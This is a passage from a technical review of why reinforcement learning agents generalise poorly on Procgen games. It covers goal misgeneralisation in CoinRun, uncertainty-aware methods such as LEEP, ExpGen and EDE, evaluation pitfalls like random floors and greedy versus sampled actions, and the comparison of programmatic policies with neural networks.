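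Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, $w$. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi \cdot K w$, where the matrix $K$ describes how quickly agents learn about each feature and how far they confuse one with another. The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to go to the object. The method then simulates training by adjusting $w$ to make reaching the current goal more likely, with an entropy bonus of weight $b$ that stops the value from growing for ever. With no distractor, a stage that runs to completion changes the starting numbers $w_0$ to

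$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/b - \phi \cdot K w_0}{\lVert K^{\top} \phi \rVert^2}\, K^{\top}\phi .$$

The fraction compares the value the goal needs, $1/b$, with the value it already has. If the new goal shares a feature with an earlier one, it starts with some value, so the fraction is small and the agent learns little about the rest of the object. The same formula also explains why old goals persist, because the update moves $w$ only in the direction $K^{\top}\phi$ and leaves what the agent learned in other directions unchanged.

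The model has 57 settings, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, it could also predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so we can't yet learn much from the model about the effect of order.

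Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that preferences vary considerably between seeds, so some of what the model attributes to an agent's training history may be luck, though the large number of agents should average out part of it. The model also compares only objects and can't represent a place or a direction, so it can't predict whether a CoinRun agent will learn to seek the coin or to run right.

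### Is any answer the right one?

If the training levels fit two goals equally well, it's fair to ask why learning one of them counts as a mistake. The forum post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects that the term "misgeneralization" suggests a system had the intended concept and extended it badly, when it may never have had the concept at all. One commenter complains that the word implies some natural correct generalisation. The reply is that "wrong" means wrong by the programmer's intention, as when software runs smoothly but doesn't do what its author wanted.

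A stronger reply for CoinRun is that the reward function also covers the moved-coin levels, where reaching the coin still earns 10 points and reaching the wall earns nothing. The task therefore has a right answer, even though the training levels don't show what it is. The objection works better for the yellow gem, because no reward in training favoured lines over yellow things. Langosco and colleagues themselves call that result misgeneralisation only "if" the designer wanted lines. Brown and Young avoid the problem by using the term "goal generalisation" instead of "goal misgeneralisation".

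Another objection is that the term "goal" adds nothing to "shortcut", because the agent is relying on the coin's usual position, a cue that goes with reward in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept the similarity but distinguish a shortcut reward function from a shortcut policy. On their account, the agent has in effect learned to pursue the wrong thing and can use all its skills to do so.

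Whether that distinction is useful depends on the case. "Keep right and avoid obstacles" describes the CoinRun agent well, and a device that only reacts to what is in front of it could follow that rule without having a goal. The cheese maze makes a stronger case for talking about goals, because reaching the same corner of a new maze takes a different series of turns each time, which a goal would predict and a short list of reactions would not. Shah and colleagues use "goal" only in this sense, counting a system as having one if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. In a comment under the forum post, a co-author of the 2022 CoinRun paper calls that paper's own definition flawed in many ways, partly because whatever an agent pursues internally may not be the same kind of thing as a reward function.

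The difference also matters for choosing a remedy. Clearer features should help an agent that fails because it confuses a coin with the background. But an agent that fails because running right was always rewarded could detect the coin perfectly and still run past it. Similarly, the Pong agents failed despite receiving exact object positions. A later section covers whether the CoinRun networks detect the coin at all.

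## The view that agents ignore their own uncertainty

Even with sound features and the right goal, an agent can fail on a new level because its training did not determine what to do there. Some mistakes are unavoidable when training levels are few, but on the uncertainty view, much of the poor performance comes from how the agent acts after a mistake. Standard algorithms produce agents that act as if the right action were certain, so an agent can carry on with a plan that has just failed. The maze agent, for example, bumped around the same corner until its 200 steps ran out.

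### A visible game with something hidden

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, introduce the idea with an imaginary robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. With enough practice, the robot reads all the training zoos' maps correctly, so an algorithm that maximises training reward teaches it to use the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows.

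The map contains everything the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know how to read every new map, and this has the same effect as a hidden fact about the zoo. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the limits of the agent's knowledge.

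Formally, let $D$ be the evidence from the training levels, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be one version of the whole game that is consistent with it. ($\mathcal{M}$ isn't a single level. It specifies what would happen in every level, including the ones the agent has never seen.) Given some prior beliefs, Bayes' rule assigns each version a probability $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP starts by drawing a version at random from this distribution. The agent plays that version to the end, seeing the ordinary state $s$ but not $\mathcal{M}$. Its average return is

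$$J_{\text{epi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)}\left[ J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \right].$$

If the prior is right, this is the expected return at test time. The best policy for new levels is therefore the one that does best on average over all the versions still possible. Standard training instead looks for the policy that does best on the training levels, where there is no uncertainty.

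There is only one game, but the agent's limited knowledge leaves several versions of it possible. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the idea to agents that learn from a fixed record of past play, and on this basis distinguishes it from meta-reinforcement learning, where the tasks themselves vary.

### Guessing until right

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. An agent has to label a picture and guesses until it is right, up to 20 times. It gives one label a probability of 60% and another 40%.

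| Strategy | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|
| Always guess the favourite | 8 |
| Guess at random, in the best fixed proportions | about 1 |
| Remember a wrong guess and switch | 0.4 |

Always guessing the favourite is right at once 60% of the time, but otherwise it wastes all 20 tries, and $0.4 \times 20 = 8$. An agent that remembers its guesses makes one mistake at most. Without memory, suppose it guesses the favourite with probability $q$ each time. Ignoring the limit on tries, which hardly matters here, its average number of mistakes is

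$$0.6\,\frac{1-q}{q} + 0.4\,\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is smallest, at 0.98, when $q$ is about 0.55. Ghosh and colleagues derive the general rule: without memory, the agent should guess each label in proportion to the square root of its probability.

If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary image classification, it should guess the label it thinks is most likely. But with 20 tries, always guessing that label is the best strategy that doesn't use memory of earlier guesses only if the agent is at least about 99.5% sure of it.

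Ghosh and colleagues ran a version of this task with pictures of clothing in ten categories. Before training DQN on 10,000 images, they filled its memory with every possible guess for every image, so poor exploration couldn't explain the result. On new images, the agent either guessed right immediately or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. A variant that guessed at random after its first mistake did better. So did an agent that used a separately trained classifier to try the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training images.

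An agent in a maze can fail in the same way. If it walks into a wall, the screen doesn't change, so a policy with no memory and no randomness will keep walking into the wall forever. PPO agents usually sample their actions, which makes them less likely to get stuck.

### When the best training policy is a bad bet

A policy can be the best one in almost every version of a game and still score lower on average than random play. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of versions and loses 200 points per step in the other 1%. On average it loses 1.01 points per step. An agent that chooses at random, with equal probability, between this action and doing nothing loses half as much.

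The best choice on average may even be wrong in every version. Say there are two equally likely games. One button earns 1 point in the first game and loses 2 in the second, while another button does the reverse. Doing nothing earns 0. An agent without memory should do nothing, although in each game one of the buttons would earn a point. An agent with memory could press one button, see the reward and then know which game it is in.

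Adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching tree in which the reward is at either the far left or the far right. The best agent without memory picks a side at random and sticks to it, so it finds the reward half the time. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of nine further branches, its chance drops to about 19%. An agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain, but an entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere.

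These cases are constructed, so they show what can happen, not how often it does. The difficulty also disappears if one policy is best in every version that fits the training data. CoinRun is closer to this than a maze game is, because running right and jumping over things works fairly well on most levels, whereas each maze needs its own route.

### Four linked policies

Ghosh and colleagues can't list every version of a video game consistent with 200 training levels, so they approximate the list with a method called LEEP ("linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP"). LEEP trains four PPO policies, each on its own set of levels drawn with replacement from the training levels. The sets overlap but differ, so if the policies prefer different actions in some situation, the training levels probably don't determine the best action there.

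LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}.$$

If all four policies give "left" a 90% probability, the combined policy goes left 90% of the time. If one gives "left" 90% and another gives "right" 90%, it chooses each half the time. The combined policy is more random where the policies disagree, but without memory it can't rule out what it has already tried.

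During training, each policy also pays a penalty for differing from the combined one:

$$L(\pi_i) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Without this penalty, the four policies could each do well in different ways but form a useless policy when combined.

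Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games where earlier work had found large gaps between performance on training levels and new levels. On new levels, LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist (a maze with locks and keys) and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish, where a fish eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, while LEEP did not.

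An ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP. Some of LEEP's gain may therefore come from using several policies. Averaging many noisy predictors often improves accuracy, even when the method doesn't account for uncertainty.

### Searching when the policies disagree

Random moves are a poor way to search a maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, therefore trained a separate policy just to explore. It ignores the game's rewards and earns

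$$r_t = \log \left\lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{near}} \right\rVert$$

for each step, where $s_t$ is a shrunken copy of the current screen and $s_t^{\text{near}}$ is the second most similar screen from earlier in the episode. The agent earns more when the screen is unlike what it has already seen. In Maze, it learned to visit every square it could reach while avoiding the cheese, since taking the cheese ends the episode.

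Exploring carried over to new levels much better than seeking the game's reward did. With 200 training mazes, the exploration score fell by 1.7% on new mazes, while the score of agents trained on the game's reward fell by 38.8%. The 1.7% may be a little low, because when the team varied the number of neighbours in the exploration reward, the drop ranged from 7.7% to 19.7%, still much smaller than 38.8%.

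The full method, ExpGen, adds ten ordinary PPO policies to the exploration policy. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it; otherwise it follows the exploration policy for a few steps and then checks again. In Maze, where reaching the cheese earns 10 points, ExpGen averaged 8.3 on new levels, so it solved about 83% of them. PPO averaged 5.6 and LEEP 6.6.

A comparison in Maze helps to separate the parts of the method:

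| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, random actions when policies disagree | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

(ExpGen's score differs slightly from the 8.3 above because it comes from another table in the same paper.) Detecting disagreement and acting at random added only 0.6 points to PPO's score. Replacing the random actions with a good search added another 2.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from searching well, and an agent needs that skill as well as a way to detect its own uncertainty.

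Memory alone did not help, even though the best policy for an uncertain agent generally uses memory. This is probably because an agent that has mastered its training levels rarely gets lost in them, so it has little chance to practise recovering.

### Exploring more during training

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) describe a different gap in agents' knowledge in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that quickly finds a good route through a training level stops visiting the rest of it, so it never learns what to do if it ends up there.

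They demonstrate this on a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right. At test time, it starts in the bottom left. The agent keeps a separate value for every action in every square, so it can't fail by learning the wrong features. With ordinary random exploration, it learned the best route from the training start but did badly from the new one. With a bonus for actions it had rarely tried, it reliably found the best route from both.

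This is clear evidence that an agent can fail without any fault in its representation. It is less clearly evidence for the epistemic POMDP, because the agent could have visited the bottom left during training but didn't. Exploration also wasn't the only remedy, since two methods that learn from whole episodes rather than single steps did better than the basic agent even with simple exploration.

For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues built EDE, a version of DQN with five sets of outputs that share the same visual features. In training it picks the action with the highest value of

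$$Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\hat{\sigma}(s,a),$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ measures how much the five sets disagree and $\varphi$ sets the size of the bonus. This draws the agent towards actions it knows little about. EDE's median score across the 16 games was almost three times that of the method it was built on.

### Demonstrators who couldn't see the maze

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate people playing Maze and Heist. One group of players saw the whole level. The others, the "blindfolded experts", saw only the area right around their character and had to search for the goal. The agents imitating each group used the same network and learned from recordings of the full screen, so they had the same information.

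In the main comparison, the imitators learned each game from 4,000 recordings on 200 levels. Both kinds of imitator did about equally well on those levels. On new levels, the imitators of blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the scores of those that copied fully informed players fell slightly. A smaller comparison in Maze used 2,000 recordings on 100 levels. The imitators of blindfolded players scored 6.37 on new mazes, against 3.35 for the imitators of fully informed players. Blindfolded players take longer routes, so each of their recordings contains more steps. When the team gave the imitators of fully informed players 4,608 recordings, which contained slightly more steps in total than the 2,000 blindfolded ones, they still scored only 3.65.

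The paper includes a theoretical bound in which the error on new tasks grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}},$$

where $I$ is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Blindfolding the demonstrator reduces $I$, which has the same effect on this term as adding tasks. The bound also has a term for how far the demonstrator falls short of the best play, so the blindfold can't be too severe.

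A test with a robot arm shows both effects. People guided the arm to insert pegs into holes of two shapes, and the robot learned to imitate them before trying two new shapes, a plus and an ellipse. After demonstrations with a clear view, it succeeded 20% of the time with the plus and 17% with the ellipse. When the demonstrators couldn't see the shape of the hole, its success rates rose to 100% and 96%. Heavy visual noise helped much less. The demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot managed 21% and 54%.

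Poor features alone are unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, because both used the same pictures and type of network. But searching players visit more of the maze, including dead ends that an informed player never enters. Their imitators may do better because their training examples include recoveries from wrong turns, and matching the number of steps doesn't rule this out. The robot results also fit this explanation, since success with the two training shapes also rose, from 71% and 67% to 96% for both.

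### Which games improve

If neglected uncertainty were the main cause of the generalisation gap, methods that address it should help in most games. The table gives scores on new levels after 25 million training steps on 200 levels. The EDE scores come from Jiang and colleagues and the rest from Zisselman and colleagues. The second column gives Procgen's baseline score for an agent that can't see the screen.

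| Game | No visual input | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Jumper | 3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| CoinRun | 5 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| BigFish | 1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 0.7 |

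The clearest gains from handling uncertainty at test time are in Maze and Heist, where a wrong turn usually only wastes time, so an agent can safely search. In many of the other games, a wrong move is fatal. IDAAC, a method designed to make features insensitive to details that vary between levels, scored 18.5 in BigFish, far above ExpGen's 6.0, but did no better than PPO in Maze. Agents therefore seem to fail for different reasons in different games.

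LEEP beat PPO in only three of the 16 games at this length of training. In several others it failed to learn the training levels, so its low scores there are little evidence of how well it generalises. In Miner, for example, it scored 1.9 on its training levels, against 11.3 for PPO. After 50 million steps, it beat PPO in five of the ten games that Zisselman and colleagues tested, including all four from the original study.

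Some of ExpGen's gains can't be due to exploration. The team chose the required level of agreement separately for each game, and in five games, including CoinRun and StarPilot, they set it to one policy out of ten. Any action meets that threshold, so the agent never switches to exploring. Its six-point lead over PPO in StarPilot must have another source, perhaps a difference between the team's own PPO agents and the published scores they used for comparison. The lead in Maze can be attributed to exploration more confidently, because the results there differ widely between agents with and without a good search.

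EDE's results are almost the reverse of ExpGen's. It did extremely well in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot but scored below the baseline that receives no visual input in Maze, Heist and Miner. Much of its success comes from learning the training levels better. In BigFish, EDE scored 27.5 on training levels and 22.1 on new ones, while PPO scored 9.2 and 3.7 in the same study. Exploration raised both scores but left the gap between them almost unchanged, at 5.4 for EDE and 5.5 for PPO.

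Jiang and colleagues also gave DQN the identity of the training level it was playing, to test whether hidden information was limiting its performance. This did not improve its training scores. Jiang and colleagues conclude that partial observability may not be the main problem in training, but this is only weak evidence against Ghosh and colleagues, whose argument is about new levels.

### Separating uncertainty from the other explanations

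Like the memorisation view, the uncertainty view predicts a smaller gap with more training levels, because more levels rule out more of the possible versions of the game. Both views can also be true of the same agent, which may choose wrongly at first on a new level because it memorised its training levels, and then fail to recover because it ignores its uncertainty.

The difference from the shortcut view is easier to test. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see only its own position, so there were no misleading visual cues to learn. The agent still solved 85% of its training mazes, apparently by working out from its movements which maze it was in. On new mazes it did no better than a random policy. Removing incidental details therefore doesn't stop an agent from memorising, and this agent needed a way to search new mazes.

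However, good search may generalise for a simpler reason than uncertainty. Someone can explore many mazes by keeping a hand on the right-hand wall, which requires looking only at the neighbouring squares, whereas finding the shortest route requires looking at the whole maze. The exploration policy and the imitators of blindfolded players may have done well partly because their skill was easier to learn.

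The moved coin shows a limit of using ensembles to detect uncertainty. An ideal learner would account for both goals that fit its training levels, and would pick up the coin on its way to the wall because the detour is short. LEEP's four policies would probably not disagree enough to reveal this ambiguity, because they would all train with the coin in its usual place and learn that running right earns reward. Random differences between networks might lead some of them to go for the coin, as they led some agents to go for the gem instead of the line, but nothing in the method makes this likely.

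## The view that part of the failure lies in the measurement

A generalisation gap is the difference between two average scores, and both depend on choices researchers make, such as how the agent picks its actions during the test, how many levels it trains on, and for how long. Some of these choices can change the gap without changing the agent, a possibility the explanations so far do not consider.

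### The random floor

An agent that presses buttons at random still solves some Procgen levels, so a low score may mean partial success or none. To tell which, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with a random agent in eight games. For each game, Keshari trained six PPO agents on 200 easy-mode levels for 8 million steps, three with IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that combines features from several scales. Every trained agent played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels. The random agent played the same draws of levels.

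Keshari also tested each network under two rules for choosing actions. Under the sampled rule, the agent draws its action from the policy's probabilities, as it does in training. Under the greedy rule, it always takes the most probable action.

| Game | Random floor, held-out | Sampled, training | Sampled, held-out | Greedy, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
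| FruitBot | −2.66 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 4.40 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

The most striking result is in Miner, where agents that sampled their actions scored five times the random floor on new levels. The same networks scored below the floor in all six runs when they chose actions greedily. A researcher could therefore report that the agents generalise fairly well or that they do worse than chance, depending on the one line of code that selects actions. In FruitBot, however, greedy actions scored higher in all six runs, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

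Heist pays 10 points for a solved level and nothing otherwise. A sampled return of 2.88 therefore means the agents solved about 29% of new levels, compared with about 32% for random play. The 95% interval for the difference in return runs from −0.86 to 0.31, so the agents may be slightly better or worse than chance. In BigFish and BossFight, the agents scored above random play on average, but the results varied too much between the two networks for Keshari to be confident of the difference. In the other five games, the sampled agents clearly scored above random play.

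Beating the floor is a lenient standard, though. It shows that an agent learned something, but an agent can do it without learning to use the picture. In Dodgeball, the agents beat random play but scored less than the 1.5 points that Procgen's baseline agent gets without seeing the screen.

### Why the two rules disagree

An agent with no memory can get stuck against a wall if it is greedy, meaning it always takes the action its network rates most probable. Suppose the network gives "left" a 40% probability and "right" 35%, and left leads into a wall. An agent that samples from these probabilities will soon try going right, but a greedy agent will keep choosing left, even though the preference is small and possibly arbitrary. A random player also escapes such traps, so a greedy agent can do worse than chance.

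Another possible explanation is that Procgen has duplicate actions. All 16 games share the same 15 actions, but Keshari found that only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects in each of the eight games in this study. In Miner, three actions all move the robot left. A network could assign a probability of 20% to each of them and 25% to "up". The total probability of moving left would then be 60%, but the greedy rule would choose up because it is the most probable single action.

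To test this, Keshari added together the probabilities of equivalent actions before taking the most probable one. This changed the kind of action chosen on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but scores in both games stayed below the floor. The result favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because Keshari used random play to work out which actions were equivalent, and some of them may have different effects in the situations that trained agents reach.

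The duplicate buttons also complicate a common check on training. Researchers sometimes treat a policy whose probabilities are still widely spread as one that has not finished learning. They measure the spread by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is 0 when the agent is certain and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ when all 15 actions are equally likely. Miner's average was 2.09, which looks quite undecided. But about 66% of that came from spreading probability over actions that do the same thing. High entropy is a reason to compare an agent with the floor, not evidence that its training failed.

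### What twelve codebases do

Published gaps would be hard to trust if studies mixed the two rules, so Keshari checked the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven use sampled actions for PPO and similar methods. Nine inherit sampling from elsewhere in the program instead of setting it explicitly in the test code. Six of the eleven also report a running average collected during training, so their scores combine results from several successive versions of the agent instead of measuring one finished agent.

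This is mostly reassuring, because every project used the same procedure for training and held-out levels, and sampling usually gives better scores when an agent doesn't strongly favor one action. Keshari doesn't claim that any published number is wrong. But the choice of procedure can confuse comparisons between different kinds of agent. EDE, the exploration method built on DQN, takes the action with the highest value 95% of the time in tests, while the PPO agents it is compared with sample theirs. This isn't a mistake, since the greedy choice is the trained policy for a method that learns values. Still, the two games where Keshari's greedy agents fell below the floor, Heist and Miner, are also among EDE's worst. Getting stuck may account for part of EDE's poor results there, which researchers could test by making its actions more random.

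Results also depend on which levels happen to be chosen for the evaluation. Procgen picks different levels each time unless researchers fix the seed. Keshari compared the two networks' held-out returns on three selections of levels, using the same longer-trained Heist agents each time. The $p$-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so the difference was statistically significant by the usual standard on some selections but not on others.

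These results may not fully apply to properly trained agents. The budget of 8 million steps is well below the standard 25 million for easy mode, and Keshari also left out the usual rescaling of rewards. On Procgen's normalised scale, the agents averaged only 0.19 on held-out levels. After short training, a policy still spreads its probability across several actions, which is when the two rules should differ most. The rules agreed in StarPilot, where the agents' probabilities were the least spread out. Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps in StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist, but not in Miner, so the Miner result, which is the most dramatic, may not hold with longer training. The Heist result did hold after 25 million steps, with sampled agents scoring 3.00 on new levels and greedy ones 0.92, against the same floor of 3.15. The study is by one independent researcher and covers one algorithm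 and half of the Procgen games.

### Small gaps and growing gaps

In the 8-million-step CoinRun runs, the agents solved only about 57% of both training and unseen levels, but the gap of 0.02 implied almost perfect generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues warned that small gaps on Procgen can be misleading in the same way. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a random policy would typically have a gap of zero.

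A random policy can even have a gap above zero if the training levels happen to be easier. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. One way to allow for this is to subtract the floor $F$ from each score first:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_F = (J_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}) - (J_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{test}}).$$

This correction reduces the gap for the 8-million-step Heist agents from 1.54 to 1.15. Each floor has a standard error of 0.24, so the difference of 0.39 could easily be noise.

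The gap is difficult to interpret even when agents are well above the floor, because in the longer runs it grew in all three games, but for different reasons.

| Game | Training return, 8M → 25M steps | Held-out return, 8M → 25M steps | Gap, 8M → 25M steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.1 → 30.0 | 18.4 → 27.9 | −0.2 → 2.1 |
| FruitBot | 24.1 → 26.9 | 22.9 → 21.0 | 1.2 → 5.9 |
| Heist | 4.4 → 6.9 | 2.9 → 3.0 | 1.5 → 3.9 |

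In StarPilot, agents became much better at new levels, and the gap appeared only because they improved even more on the old ones. Anyone choosing an agent by its gap would pick the worse player. In FruitBot, held-out return fell while training return rose, which is what overfitting usually looks like. In Heist, agents learned their training levels and gained nothing measurable on new ones. (The longer runs also played 256 copies of the game at once instead of 16, so the number of steps wasn't the only difference.)

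Kirk and colleagues do see some use for the gap. If one method scores higher on new levels but has a much larger gap, a cautious user might prefer the other, because its training score better predicts its score on new levels. They recommend reporting the gap only alongside held-out return.

The size of the gap also depends on how many training levels the benchmark's designers chose. CoinRun's gap shrank from 32.8 percentage points to 0.3 as the training set grew, so a theory has no single "CoinRun gap" to explain. Procgen's designers set the hard-mode standard at 500 training levels to make it difficult, so the large gap there is intended.

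Comparisons between methods can also depend on the number of training levels. A researcher who compared IMPALA-CNN and Nature-CNN after training on only 100 CoinRun levels would conclude that the network's design doesn't matter, because the two networks' generalization gaps differ only with larger training sets.

### What a seed cannot control

Kirk and colleagues make the broader criticism that a benchmark built only on procedural generation is a poor tool for finding out why agents fail. The experimenter supplies a seed and the generator decides the layout, artwork and enemies all at once, so the experimenter's only real choice is how many levels to train on. If the agent then fails on a new level, nobody can tell which difference from the training levels was responsible.

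In a simulator with separate settings for friction and gravity, researchers can train an agent on levels where only one of the two varies at a time. They can then test it on familiar values, new combinations of familiar values, or values outside the training range. An agent that passed the first test but failed the second would have learned to handle changes in friction or gravity alone, but not both together. Researchers who have only a list of seeds can't run any of these tests unless they first label the levels or take apart the generator's code.

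The moved-coin experiment supports the criticism, because the most informative test anyone has run on CoinRun required researchers to change the game. Kirk and colleagues still acknowledge that procedural generation is often the only good way to get enough variety. They recommend combining it with settings that the researcher controls, as some benchmarks already did.

Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, applied this idea to Procgen. They rewrote all 16 games to expose more than 200 settings, such as the number of sections in a Ninja level, the starting size of the fish in BigFish, and how far the player can see. The program can also report each level's settings as the agent plays it. Each game step takes only about 10% longer than in the original. Tan and colleagues show that levels within easy mode vary greatly in difficulty and that some are harder than levels in hard mode, so the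 choice of mode, the benchmark's one built-in control, doesn't reliably indicate how hard an individual level is.

*C-Procgen* has no standard test, and Tan and colleagues admit that its many settings make results hard to compare between studies. They didn't use it to divide the Procgen gap into its causes. In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (2024), they later found that learning shifts gradually from easy kinds of level to hard ones. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' explanation of why training scores sometimes rise with more levels.

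Other researchers have built new games instead. *CARL* (2021) offers tasks in which the agent can receive the settings directly. It argues that when the settings appear only in the picture, a test mixes two skills: recognising the kind of level and knowing how to play it. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) uses *CARL*, and *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces its own platform game. Both repeat the complaint about Procgen.

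Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, went furthest in separating the causes. Their platform game keeps the rules and rewards fixed and changes only how the game looks, across 34 pairs of training and test conditions. Let $s$ be the true state of the game, $o$ the picture the agent sees, and $\xi$ the visual settings, which determine the probability $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ of each picture. An agent without memory then behaves as if it followed

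$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s).$$

Only the agent's action probabilities depend on $\xi$, so any real change in the score must come from a change in them. New backgrounds and colour filters often ruined PPO agents' play, while changes to the character's own appearance did much less harm. Some changes left the agents able to move forward but not to finish the level. Return alone can hide this failure because the agents still earn reward for progress.

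These results support the shortcut view, because the rules never changed. They don't show how much of Procgen's gap has a visual cause, since *KAGE-Bench* is a different game with visual changes that its designers picked.

### Programs against networks

Uncontrolled differences between training set-ups can also make one kind of agent look better than another. Several influential studies had reported that programmatic policies, short programs made of rules such as "if the way ahead is clear, move", cope with new conditions better than neural networks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparisons with small changes to how the networks were trained.

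One of them used a car-racing simulator, TORCS. Networks drove faster than programs on the training tracks but crashed on new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks failed because they drove too fast for sharper turns. The reward at each step was

$$\beta V \cos\theta - \lvert V \sin\theta \rvert - V \lvert d \rvert,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 makes speed less attractive. On the easier training track, the average lap then slowed from 54 seconds to 77, while the program took 61. The original networks had all crashed on both related test tracks, but 76% and 69% of the cautious ones completed them. On the harder pair of test tracks, all the cautious networks succeeded. These figures cover only networks that had learned to finish their training track, which was 13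 of 30 on the easier one and 4 of 15 on the harder one. The cautious reward fixed the crashes but left training quite unreliable.

In Karel, a grid world where a robot moves around and handles markers, the programs were given only the squares next to the robot. A convolutional network given the whole grid could solve small mazes but scored zero on a 100-by-100 grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the neighbouring squares and its own last action, and it scored perfectly on the large grid in four of five tasks, including the maze. A more complex network with memory had also been given only the neighbouring squares and mostly failed, so the restricted view wasn't enough by itself.

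The result is less clear on the third task, getting a car out of a parking space. DQN succeeded in 86% of attempts in training and 18% in tighter spaces, while the programs succeeded in 26% and 16%. The programs' success rate fell much less, but DQN's was still slightly higher in the test. However, 2 of 30 programs solved every test case and none of the 15 networks did. The later version of the work, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), concludes that networks can match or exceed programs across the three benchmarks, but the 2025 parking figures support this only weakly.

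The later paper distinguishes whether a type of agent can represent a solution that generalises from whether training can find it. The old comparisons treated a failure to find such a solution as an inability to represent one. Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a maze with wide corridors, where they expect programs to keep a real advantage. A program search solved it at both sizes they tried, while PPO rarely solved even the smaller one. But the 2025 paper says that the winning program's search method assumes the agent can jump between distant squares, so this comparison doesn't isolate the type of agent either.

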